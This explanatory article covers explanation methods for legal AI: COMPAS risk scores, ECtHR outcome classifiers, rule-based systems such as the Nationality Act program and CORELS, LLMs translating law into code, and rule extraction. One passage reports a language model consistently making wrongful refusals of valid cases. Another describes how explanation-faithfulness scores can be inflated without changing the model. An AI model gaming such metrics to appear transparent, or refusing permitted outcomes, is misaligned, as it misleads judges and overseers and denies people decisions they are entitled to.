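# Explanation Methods for AI in Legal Decision-Making: Reliability and Limits

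## Legal AI systems and what makes an explanation reliable

Explanation methods for artificial intelligence (AI) are techniques for describing how an AI system arrived at an output, or which parts of its input mattered. The research field is called explainable AI. In law, the outputs include risk scores for defendants, predictions of how a court will rule, and drafts of a court's reasons. A judge may want an explanation to decide how much weight to give a risk score, and a defendant may want one to contest the score. Both need the explanation to describe the system accurately, but its accuracy is hard to check.

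### A score, a classifier and a drafting model

COMPAS computes risk scores from a table of facts about a person. Northpointe, an American company now called equivant, developed it in 2004. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's fact sheet, *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, describes an assessment of 137 items that includes an interview and takes about an hour per person. The items cover criminal history and the current charge, as well as family, employment, living situation and personality. equivant's *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) presents the tool as part of a software suite with modules for every stage from pretrial to parole.

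The software turns the answers into scores on separate scales. For the failure-to-appear scale, Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) sets the bands at 1–4 for low risk, 5–7 for medium and 8–10 for high. The main inputs are earlier failures to appear, current charges for failure to appear, reoffending on community placement, general criminal involvement and unstable housing. According to Northpointe's *FAQ Document*, the company developed the general recidivism scale to predict any arrest, for a misdemeanor or a felony, within two years of the assessment. A high score therefore indicates a higher risk of arrest, not necessarily of conviction, and minor and serious arrests count equally. Whether the tool treats Black defendants unfairly has been in dispute since ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016), an analysis that the company rejects.

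Other systems take text as input. The European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) in Strasbourg decides whether states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights, and researchers have long used its published judgments to train classifiers. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (2024) describes the task, called outcome prediction, as using the facts of a case to predict whether a particular law was breached. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) built a recent example on LEGAL-BERT, a neural network pretrained on a large body of legal text. They collected 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without, and used a balanced sample of 1,573 each. LEGAL-BERT can process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and the cases in the sample averaged about 4,300, so they split each case into chunks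 and added a layer that combines the chunks into one prediction per case. The classifier's F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, was 0.77 out of a possible 1.

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) takes a blunter approach to the length limit. Its LEGAL-BERT model, trained and tested on 11,000 ECtHR cases, receives only the first 256 and last 256 tokens of each document. About 80% of the documents are longer than 512 tokens, so we know before running any explanation method that the middle of those documents played no part in the model's predictions.

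Finally, a language model can draft the decision itself, writing text token by token. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court in southern China built such a system for its judges in 2024. According to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), the system analyses the facts of a case, retrieves precedents and generates the reasoning of the judgment. Liu and Li (2024), in *How do judges use large language models*, report that the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasoning for it, and the judge revises the text. The system is designed to write the reasons after the judge's initial decision, so they did not produce that decision. Zheng (2026), in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, reports that the system now covers 85 judicial procedures and that the average judge in the city handled 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before. At about three cases per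 working day, judges probably have little time to examine each draft closely.

Elsewhere the models have a smaller role. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. The judges who received an assistant called JudgeGPT used it mainly for legal research and help with writing.

### Black boxes and interpretable models

A black box is a model whose path from input to output people cannot follow, because the model is secret or too complex. COMPAS is proprietary, so an outsider can read the questionnaire and the resulting risk band but not the calculation between them. Anyone can download LEGAL-BERT and inspect its roughly hundred million internal numbers, but they still would not know why it predicted a violation. A court order to disclose could therefore reveal a secret formula, but it would not make a neural network's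 predictions understandable.

An interpretable model is simple enough that a person can follow its whole calculation. *Explainable AI and Law* (Richmond, Muddamsetty and colleagues, 2023) lists linear regression, decision trees and rule-based systems among the usual examples. For models that nobody can follow in this way, a separate procedure can produce a post-hoc explanation after the model has given its output. This leaves the model and its accuracy unchanged, but the procedure can make its own errors, and its explanation is not guaranteed to match what the model did.

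An explanation can also be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the model's behaviour over all cases. In *Explainable NLLP*, Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues surveyed 40 papers on explaining AI systems that process legal text. Only a handful offered global explanations, and those came directly from simple models, for example from the weights a linear classifier gives to words. They found no global post-hoc explanations.

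Explanations of individual decisions can miss discrimination that shows up only across many cases, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal illustrates. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes how the Dutch tax authorities built fraud risk profiles with a black-box algorithm that was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. Families then had to pay back support they had received lawfully. An explanation of one family's file might have mentioned nationality, but only a global explanation, covering thousands of files, could have shown the doubled rate.

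### Cause, law and persuasion

Suppose a classifier predicts that a state violated the right to a fair trial, and a post-hoc method highlights a paragraph about a nine-year wait for judgment. A reader may want to know what caused the prediction, whether the prediction is legally correct, or only whether the highlighted paragraph is convincing. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. The model may have relied on the respondent state's name because that state often loses. The nine-year wait may still be a violation, and a lawyer may still find the highlighted paragraph persuasive.

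Richmond and colleagues distinguish legal justification from causal explanation. Most legal systems require courts and authorities to give reasons, which serve to justify a decision as a proper use of their power. An explanation in the AI sense describes how the system produced its output. The two can support each other, since a causal explanation helps to find errors and discrimination that a good justification would hide, but Richmond and colleagues warn against confusing them.

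It is also harder to establish whether an output is legally correct than benchmark scores suggest. Namazov and colleagues re-examined an ECtHR dataset that Chalkidis and colleagues published in 2019. Of the 3,549 training cases labelled "non-violation", only 652 were real non-violations. Most of the others were applications that the Court had rejected as inadmissible without deciding on the merits, so a model could match every label in that set and still get the law badly wrong.

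The most important distinction for testing explanation methods is between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the model's output, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. The standard statement of this distinction is in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of AI that deals with text. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. An explanation that looks odd at least makes the judge cautious.

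Several natural ways of testing explanations do not measure faithfulness. Expert ratings measure plausibility, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with the passages that a human annotator marked as decisive has a similar flaw. When a model gets a case wrong, a faithful explanation should show the factors that produced the error, however bad they are as reasons.

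Measuring whether users decide better with explanations than without also does not show whether the explanations are accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights would reflect what the model did.

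Jacovi and Goldberg extend the suspicion to models that supposedly explain themselves. Researchers once treated attention weights, the internal numbers that set how strongly a network draws on each token, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that. They also think it pointless to demand perfect faithfulness. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it leaves something out and will differ from the model on some input. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is on a particular task and for particular inputs.

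### Measuring faithfulness

If human judgement cannot test faithfulness, the evidence has to come from the model's behaviour. The two usual measures apply to a rationale, a passage of the input text identified as the basis for a prediction. Both measure how much the model's confidence changes when the text is altered and the model is run again. Let $x$ be the full text, $y$ the outcome the model predicted, $R$ the rationale, and $p(y|x)$ the probability the model assigns to $y$ given the full text.

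Sufficiency measures how well the rationale supports the prediction on its own:

$$\text{sufficiency} = 1 - \max(0,\ p(y|x) - p(y|R))$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence the model loses when the rationale is missing:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \max(0,\ p(y|x) - p(y|x \text{ without } R))$$

In an invented case, the classifier assigns a violation a probability of 0.90 when given the full text, and the rationale is two sentences about the nine-year wait.

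- **Sufficiency.** On the two sentences alone the classifier gives 0.80. The loss is 0.10, so sufficiency is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90.
- **Comprehensiveness.** On the text without the two sentences it gives 0.60. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30.

The two sentences alone nearly reproduce the model's prediction, but the rest of the text also supports it, so the model did not rely only on those sentences. The max(0, …) handles cases where confidence rises when the rest of the text is removed. If the two sentences alone had produced 0.97, the formula would treat the loss as zero and sufficiency would be 1.

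Published sufficiency figures use two different definitions, so anyone comparing them has to check which one applies. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, defines sufficiency as the difference $p(y|x) - p(y|R)$, so lower is better. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) reverses the scale so that higher is better and limits it to the range from 0 to 1, which gives the formula above. El Kacemi and colleagues report a sufficiency of about 0.13 for their unmodified ECtHR model when only the top 1% of tokens remain. On their scale, where lower is better, that is a small loss; in the version used here, the score would be at least 0.87.

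One known weakness of these measures is that repetition in a text can lower comprehensiveness. Carton and colleagues give the example of an online comment containing two personal attacks, only one of which the annotator had marked. The marked attack scored 1.0 on sufficiency but 0.001 on comprehensiveness, because with it removed the model could still use the other one. Court documents are highly repetitive, so low comprehensiveness on legal text may often mean only that the same fact appears twice.

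A model's default answer can also distort both measures. One of their classifiers predicted "no attack" even for an empty page, so a nearly empty rationale scored 0.971 on sufficiency and 0.0 on comprehensiveness. To correct for this, they rescale both measures against the empty page. If the classifier in the invented case gives a violation a probability of 0.40 on a blank text, the blank text has a sufficiency of 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. The rationale's sufficiency becomes (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80, and its comprehensiveness becomes 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. Namazov and colleagues used similarly rescaled measures on their ECtHR classifier, but the legal expert who then read the rationales still found most of them unconvincing.

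Passages that people choose can also score badly on these measures. In five of the six datasets that Carton and colleagues examined, human rationales had lower sufficiency for RoBERTa, the most accurate model they tried, than for much simpler classifiers. The annotators marked what ought to decide the matter, and the model may have used something else, so the lower scores need not mean that either the annotators or the measures were wrong.

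More worryingly, the scores can be inflated. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports an added procedure that raises them without changing the model's F1 score. On a dataset of medical trial reports, comprehensiveness rose from 0.05 to 0.65 even when tokens were scored at random. Both measures depend on how a model behaves on texts with words removed, which do not occur in ordinary use, so a vendor that wants to look transparent could tune that behaviour separately. The scores are better evidence when the people reporting them do not benefit from a high result.

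### An invented detention model

For a neural network nobody has the true account of its reasons against which to check an explanation. A model small enough to work out by hand does come with one. The detention model below is invented: no court uses it, and it does not imitate COMPAS. It takes three yes/no facts about a defendant, each worth 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- $P$: a charge is pending in another case
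- $F$: the defendant has failed to appear in court before
- $Y$: the defendant is under 25

$$\text{score} = 0.10 + 0.20P + 0.10F + 0.10Y + 0.30PF$$

The last term adds 0.30 only when $P$ and $F$ are both 1. The model advises detention at a score of 0.50 or more. With three yes/no facts there are eight possible defendants:

| Pending charge (P) | Earlier failure to appear (F) | Under 25 (Y) | Score | Advice |
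| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | release |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | release |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | release |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | release |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | release |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | release |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | detain |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | detain |

The case to explain is in the bottom row, where the defendant has $P = F = Y = 1$ and a score of 0.80.

Suppose the judge reads that the model advised detention because the defendant is young and has missed court before. This explanation is plausible, but it omits the pending charge, which the advice also depended on. A defendant with only the first two facts would score 0.30 and be released. Bail law, not the model's arithmetic, determines whether an unproven charge should count towards detention.

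Age adds 0.10 to the score of every defendant under 25 but doesn't change the advice for any of them. A full explanation of the 0.80 score therefore has to include age, but an explanation of the advice to detain can leave it out.

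## Systems that decide by written rules

Anyone can explain the invented detention model exactly, because its whole formula is on the page. Some real systems also show all their rules. People write these rules by hand, usually from a statute, or an algorithm learns a short list of them from past cases. The rules a reader sees are the ones that compute the output, so no test is needed to confirm that the explanation is faithful. The explanation can still rest on wrong facts or on rules that misstate the law.

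### A statute written as logic

In the summer of 1983, Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic without a lawyer's help. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) report that the whole translation had about 500 rules and that a working demonstration ran about 150 of them. They wrote the rules in an extended form of Prolog, a programming language in which each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions.

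Section 1(1) of the Act covers people born in the United Kingdom after it took effect on 1 January 1983. In simplified form, the rule is:

- **Conclusion:** person X became a British citizen on date D under section 1(1).
- **Conditions:** X's birthplace is in the UK, D is X's date of birth, D is no earlier than 1 January 1983, and X had a qualifying parent on D.

Another rule defines a qualifying parent as one who was a British citizen or settled in the UK on that date. The sample consultation asks whether a boy called Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984, and it runs like this:

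1. The program starts from the conclusion and looks for a rule that ends in it. It finds that Peter is a citizen if he is alive, acquired citizenship at some earlier date and has not lost it since.
2. Each condition becomes a new question. If another rule can answer it, the program applies that rule, and otherwise it asks the user. The user enters that Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983.
3. The program asks who Peter's father is. The user types "why" instead of answering, and the program prints the rules that led to the question: a father is a parent, a parent who was a citizen on 3 May 1983 qualifies, and a qualifying parent would make Peter a citizen from birth.
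4. The user names William. The program works through William's citizenship in the same way, down to whether he had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971.
5. The program confirms that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1). Typing "how" prints the rule it applied and the conditions it found satisfied. Typing "how 2" opens up the second condition, and the user can continue down to the facts entered at the start.

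The printed chain records the deduction itself. Because the rules restate the Act, the chain can also serve as a legal justification if the restatement is correct. Most explanation methods provide at most one of these, either a record of the system's reasoning or a legal justification.

Few people could keep 500 rules in mind, but Peter's case needs only a handful. Size matters, however, to anyone who wants to check the whole system. Porębski, in *Looking for the Right Paths to Use XAI in the Judiciary*, gives the example of a decision tree with 10,000 nodes, which is formally transparent but in practice unreadable even for experts.

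### Rule lists learned from data

No statute lays down who will reoffend, so rules for predicting it have to come from data. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present an algorithm called CORELS that finds the best short list of if-then rules. To use such a list, a reader starts at the top and stops at the first rule that fits. CORELS looks for the list $d$ with the lowest value of

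$$R(d) = \ell(d) + \lambda K$$

where $\ell(d)$ is the share of training cases the list gets wrong, $K$ is the number of rules and $\lambda$ is a penalty for each rule. For recidivism they set $\lambda$ at 0.005. A three-rule list that gets 33.5% of cases wrong then scores 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350, and a fourth rule is worth adding only if it brings the errors below 33.0%. With about 6,200 people in the training data, that means correcting the predictions for more than 31 of them.

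There are too many possible lists to try them all. CORELS builds each list from the top down, and rules added further down cannot undo mistakes made higher up. If those mistakes plus the penalty already reach the lowest total found so far, CORELS discards the list and every longer list that begins with it. When no lists are left to examine, the best one found is provably the best for the training data, given the candidate rules supplied.

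Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS on records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received COMPAS scores in 2013 and 2014. A typical list reads:

1. If the person is male and aged 18–20, predict reoffending.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21–22 and has two or three prior offences, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict reoffending.
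4. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

Reoffending here means a charge for a new crime within two years. Across ten splits of the data into training and test cases, the lists had a mean test accuracy of 0.665. COMPAS had an accuracy of 0.660 when a medium or high score was counted as a prediction of reoffending. The gap is much smaller than the variation between splits, so the two are about equally accurate.

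Neither COMPAS nor the short list is very accurate. About 46% of the people reoffended, so predicting "no" for everyone would be right about 54% of the time. The comparison is good evidence that COMPAS's 137 items added nothing measurable to age, sex and criminal record in this county, but much weaker evidence that a court should rely on the short list.

The list's explanations also differ from Peter's in that no statute supports them. The list predicts that a 19-year-old man with a clean record will reoffend, and the full and accurate explanation is that he is 19 and male. Those facts caused the prediction, but they would be a very poor legal reason for detaining him.

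A readable list makes it easier to debate whether the predictions are fair, though it doesn't settle the question. None of the rules CORELS selected mentioned race, even when such rules were available. Its lists still wrongly flagged Black defendants much more often than white ones, as COMPAS did. Angelino and colleagues suggest this happened because Black defendants in the data were younger on average and had more past crimes (4.4 against 2.6). Anyone can check that explanation against the list.

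### Rudin's argument and the replies

Cynthia Rudin, one of the designers of CORELS, draws on results like these in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) to argue that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model on every input, nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are.

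Even agreement on outputs is not enough for her. Criminal history and age correlate with race in her recidivism data, so an explanation could predict a model's outputs fairly well with a rule about race although the model never used race. (Rules fitted to another model in this way are the subject of the next section.)

Rudin's second claim is that interpretable models usually lose little accuracy when the data come as a table with meaningful columns. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot adjust for it. Long questionnaires also make mistakes more likely. If each input had an independent 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of assessments with 130 inputs would contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of those with three inputs.

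Cynthia Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the stricter rule, places the burden of proof on the deployer, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for high-stakes decisions.

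One reply that still has force is that much legal material is text, whereas Rudin's accuracy claim covers tables. For images, she points to networks that compare parts of a picture with learned prototypes and are nearly as accurate as ordinary networks, but a European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) judgment thousands of words long is a different problem. Both of the 2026 ECtHR classifiers described earlier use LEGAL-BERT, a black box.

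Rudin's reply about trade secrets is weaker. Based on its documentation, she thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. But nobody can charge much for a three-line rule, and she concedes that she sees no way around this except through policy. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that then become public. European law may be moving in her direction, since Prajescu and Confalonieri read the EU's AI Act as favouring transparency by design over post-hoc explanation for high-risk systems.

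The most interesting reply, which starts from Rudin's own reasoning, is that equally accurate models can disagree about individuals. Rudin argues that a dataset often allows a large set of models with nearly the best accuracy, called a Rashomon set, and that a large set probably includes a simple model. When Angelino and colleagues let CORELS use only age and prior offences, it returned a list that predicts reoffending for people with more than three priors and for under-25s with two or three. This list's accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS, but it gives the 19-year-old with a clean record the opposite prediction.

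The rules fully explain each prediction, but not why a court should use one list rather than the other. Rudin treats this choice as useful freedom for experts, but for the defendant it is another decision that needs a reason. Black boxes have the same problem at least as much, so it is hardly an argument in their favour.

Porębski would apply Rudin's position to criminal law, where unresolved doubts must favour the accused and an approximate explanation creates new doubts. He sees more room for compromise in civil cases, where speed matters more and a mistake usually means losing money rather than liberty. This distinction seems sensible for tabular risk scores, where following Rudin sacrifices little accuracy anyway.

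### Faithful explanations of wrong decisions

If the user enters the wrong birthplace for Peter, the program prints a chain of valid reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. The chain lists the birthplace, so Peter's family could spot the mistake. Short, public rules reduce such errors without eliminating them. Angelino and colleagues mention that officials have miscalculated the Public Safety Assessment, a published American risk score with only nine inputs, in serious criminal trials.

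Vague terms are harder to handle, and the Nationality Act does not define good character, reasonable excuse or sufficient knowledge of English. Sergot and colleagues let the program assume that such conditions hold and attach them to the answer, so it might conclude that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. They treated ministerial discretion similarly, by adding the condition that the Secretary of State makes the required decision. The answer states these assumptions openly, but a person must still decide whether they hold, and in a real dispute that may be the only issue.

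Errors can also enter when someone turns the law into code. Section 1(2) of the Act presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the UK was born there to a qualifying parent, unless the contrary is shown. Prolog normally treats anything it cannot prove as false. If nobody knows who the parents are, a straightforward program fails to prove that the baby has a qualifying parent and concludes that the baby has none. It then treats that conclusion as proof of the contrary and withholds citizenship, the opposite of what the Act requires.

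Sergot and colleagues noticed the problem and worked around it, partly by having the program ask the user. They compared their rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory. A machine can derive consequences from axioms rigorously, but they admitted that "there is no correspondingly rigorous way to justify the axioms themselves". Newer languages stay closer to the way statutes are drafted. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes Catala as a language in which exceptions override general rules and the programmer must state which rule has priority when two might clash. The result still depends on those priorities being correct.

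Finally, a rule can be clear and correctly programmed but still unlawful. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sought to recover overpaid welfare benefits, relied on a simple calculation. When a recipient's reported income differed from tax office data without explanation, the agency, now Services Australia, calculated some debts by averaging the tax office figure over time.

A hypothetical student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging the annual income of A$13,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$500 each, so the student appears to have A$500 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits. The student receives a debt notice despite having reported everything correctly. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the later inquiry, pointed out in The Conversation that the method assumes stable earnings all year,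 which is unlikely for students and people without regular full-time hours.

The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business's coverage of the inquiry's report. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry, estimates that the government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a A$1.2 billion settlement followed in 2020 (The New Daily, 2023). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found it "neither fair nor legal".

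A faithful explanation of one of these debts would fit in a sentence and would have exposed the flaw to anyone who knew how the benefit worked. But exposure was not enough to stop the practice. The Commission's summary records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, three years before the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone. The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored advice about the scheme's legality.

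### Neural models that find the facts

A person must enter the facts into the Nationality Act program. In a hybrid system, a neural model does this step by identifying which factors are present in the case file. A factor is a legally relevant fact pattern that favours one side, such as a long delay caused by the state. The system then applies written rules to the factors to derive the outcome. Mumford and colleagues worked on a hybrid of this kind in 2023.

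In the fair-trial example from earlier, such a system might report a violation because the proceedings were unreasonably long and the state was responsible. This explanation is faithful to how the system got from those two factors to its decision. How the network concluded from forty pages of text that the proceedings were "unreasonably long" remains opaque, and the lawyers would disagree about that vague term. A hybrid system has the network decide such terms, whereas Sergot and colleagues left them to a person.

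The design still has an advantage over a network that predicts the outcome directly, because a lawyer can check each factor against the file. However, errors accumulate across factors, so if a rule needs five factors and the network identifies each correctly 95% of the time, all five will be right in only about 77% of cases, assuming independent errors.

### Language models that translate law into code

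Instead of deciding each case itself, a language model can write the rules once, and an ordinary program can then apply them to every case. The main attraction is consistency. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested language models on rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly under an invented statute on spacecraft certification. The other seven were wrongful refusals, and when each was run ten times, all 70 answers were wrong. A prompt written to fix the problem cut the wrongful refusals from seven to four but added 20 wrongful approvals.

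A month later the model, still under the same name, got most of those cases right, with no announcement of a change. Newer models have since replaced it, so the error rate is dated, but unannounced changes are a problem for any authority that has to show how it decides. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which is piloting the alternative, in which a language model drafts the rules and a logic solver applies them. Their solver matched the answer key in all 225 benchmark cases. Since the key came from the same formal rules, this shows consistency but is weak evidence that the rules state the law correctly. Better evidence comes from their test on 949 cases from LegalBench, an outside benchmark, where the system beat three leading models.

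In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) measured how often the translation itself goes wrong. They had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into code, with one function for each cell of the form. They then tested the programs on accountant-prepared tax returns that the models had not seen. The table gives the share of returns with every evaluated line correct.

| Model | Answers directly, with web search | Writes code, first attempt | Code after self-debugging | Code after cell-by-cell repair |
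| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |

On the first attempt, the failure rate ranged from 5% to almost half. Fable 5.1 got 93.9% of individual cells right but only 55% of whole returns, because small errors spread. In self-debugging, the model revises its program after seeing how it runs. Han and colleagues' cell-by-cell method compares every cell with a correct return and regenerates the functions that produced mismatches. It did worse than self-debugging for both Claude models, but it raised the older GPT-5.5 from 17.5% to 95%, while self-debugging raised it only to 37.5%. The percentages suggest that Han and colleagues scored the direct answers on 50 returns and the programs on 40, so small differences between those columns mean little.

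These results are also relevant to Rudin's argument. Where the law amounts to calculation, the most accurate system in the test was a program that people can read, and the black box working alone was much less accurate.

Tax forms are a favourable case, though, because their instructions are written for ordinary taxpayers and leave little to interpret, and completed returns provide the correct answer for every cell. A new statute usually has neither such instructions nor known answers, and without known answers, mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) revisits code that a language model wrote in January 2024. One program called a function that didn't exist and failed immediately. Three others ran and looked plausible but were wrong, including a check that was always satisfied. The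 researchers found these three errors only while preparing the paper.

With open-textured law, it may not even be clear what counts as an error. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, asked nine language models to turn each of ten EU provisions into a tree of yes/no conditions. For each pair of trees, a solver listed the combinations of facts on which the two gave different results. Trees with closely matching structures still differed on many cases, so a lawyer comparing two versions side by side could easily miss the difference.

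The models split evenly, for example, on whether Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits the police from using AI to categorise people by race from biometric data. Legal commentators also disagree about this. Vernie and Grabmair used another language model to match the concepts in different trees, but they leave open how accurate that matching is.

The opaque step in these systems is the model's choice between possible readings of a rule. The code shows which reading the model adopted, but not why it chose that reading over the alternative. A lawyer can test the reading on difficult cases before it affects anyone. If nobody does, an official applying the rules to a real person may never learn that another reading was possible.

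## Rules extracted from a black box

A neural network has no list of rules to print, but a separate procedure can query it many times and fit a short if-then rule to its outputs. This rule can look exactly like one from CORELS or the Nationality Act program. But the network never uses the rule, so the rule's value as an explanation depends on how closely its outputs match the network's, and in which cases.

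### Rules for a single decision

LORE, short for local rule-based explanations, builds such a rule around one case. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, give the example of a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 whose loan application a model refuses. The procedure runs as follows:

1. **Generate similar applicants.** LORE copies the clerk's data, swaps values between copies and replaces some at random. Over ten rounds it favours versions that are close to the clerk without being identical. It does this once for applicants the model refuses and once for applicants it accepts, and collects about 1,000 in all.
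2. **Query the model.** The model's decision on each invented applicant becomes that applicant's label. (The search in step 1 already relies on these decisions.)
3. **Fit a small decision tree** to the labelled applicants.
4. **Read off the rule.** The clerk's path through the tree gives: if the applicant is 25 or younger, is a clerk and earns 900 or less, refuse.
5. **Read off the counter-rules.** LORE looks at the paths that end in approval and keeps those that need the fewest changes. Here an income above 900 would be enough, and so would a different job.

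Prajescu and Confalonieri consider rule-based explanations particularly well suited to civil law systems. However, the extracted rules resemble a statute only in form. The tree contains the limit of 900 because that value separated refusals from approvals among invented applicants, not because a legislature chose it.

LORE works without access to the model's internals, but it requires thousands of queries. Guidotti and colleagues assume that the parties to a court case could make them. If the tool is proprietary, the parties would probably need a court order to do so.

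A related method looks for conditions that are enough to fix the model's decision, so that the other facts hardly matter. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define two quantities for a rule $A$, where $f$ is the model, $x$ the case to explain and $z$ a random variation of it:

$$\text{precision}(A) = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A\big)$$

$$\text{coverage}(A) = P\big(z \text{ satisfies } A\big)$$

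A rule's precision is the share of inputs satisfying it that get the same decision as the case being explained. Its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy it. The search starts with no conditions and adds one at a time, estimating each candidate rule's precision by querying the model and keeping the ten best at each step. It returns the rule with the largest coverage among those that very probably reach 95% precision.

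### Global surrogates and fidelity

A global surrogate is one simple model, such as a decision tree, fitted to a black box's decisions over all cases. Fidelity measures how well it imitates them. For a surrogate $g$, a black box $f$ and $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$\text{fidelity}(g, f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i) = f(x_i)\big]$$

Each term in the sum is 1 when the surrogate and the black box give the same output and 0 otherwise. A surrogate with high fidelity can still be inaccurate, because it repeats the mistakes of the model it imitates.

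An average can also hide a poor match for some people. Suppose a tree agrees with a model on 950 of 1,000 defendants, and all 50 mismatches fall on a single branch with 100 people. The overall fidelity is 95%, but the tree matches the model for only half of the people on that branch. *ReasonX* (2026) therefore gives a separate fidelity figure for each end point of the tree, which is more relevant to a defendant than the average.

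The invented detention model detains a defendant under 25 who has a pending charge ($P$) and an earlier failure to appear ($F$). The sample for explaining this decision is the eight possible defendants. The condition "pending charge" has a precision of 2/4 = 0.50, because the model detains two of the four defendants who have a pending charge. Adding the failure to appear raises precision to 1, with a coverage of 2/8 = 0.25. Adding youth would halve the coverage without raising precision, so Anchors would return "detain if $P$ and $F$". A LORE tree fitted to the eight defendants would give the same rule, with two counter-rules: release if there is no pending charge, and release if there is no earlier failure to appear.

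As a global surrogate, "detain if P and F" matches all eight decisions, a fidelity of 1. (The rule "release everyone" already reaches 6/8 = 0.75, so a fidelity figure means little until we compare it with that of a constant answer.)

Yet a rule that matches all of a model's decisions can still omit part of its calculation. This rule leaves out the 0.10 that the model adds for youth. Suppose the jail is full and the court raises the threshold for detention from 0.50 to 0.75. The model now detains the defendant who scores 0.80 and releases the one who scores 0.70, although they differ only in age. A judge who relied on the rule would have had no warning of this.

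*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard. A surrogate must also reproduce the pattern of the model's scores and keep matching the model after researchers neutralise the parts that the rule leaves out. Comparing scores would help but might not be enough. Across the eight defendants, the detention rule's yes/no answers have a correlation of 0.93 with the model's scores, even though the rule ignores age.

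Real data also rarely contain every combination of facts, so an extracted rule can match a model's outputs using a fact the model isn't given. Suppose every defendant in a county who has both $P$ and $F$ lives in one district, and nobody else in the data lives there. "Detain if the defendant lives in that district" would then have perfect fidelity to a model that isn't given addresses. The argument over race in COMPAS is largely about this possibility.

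### The COMPAS dispute

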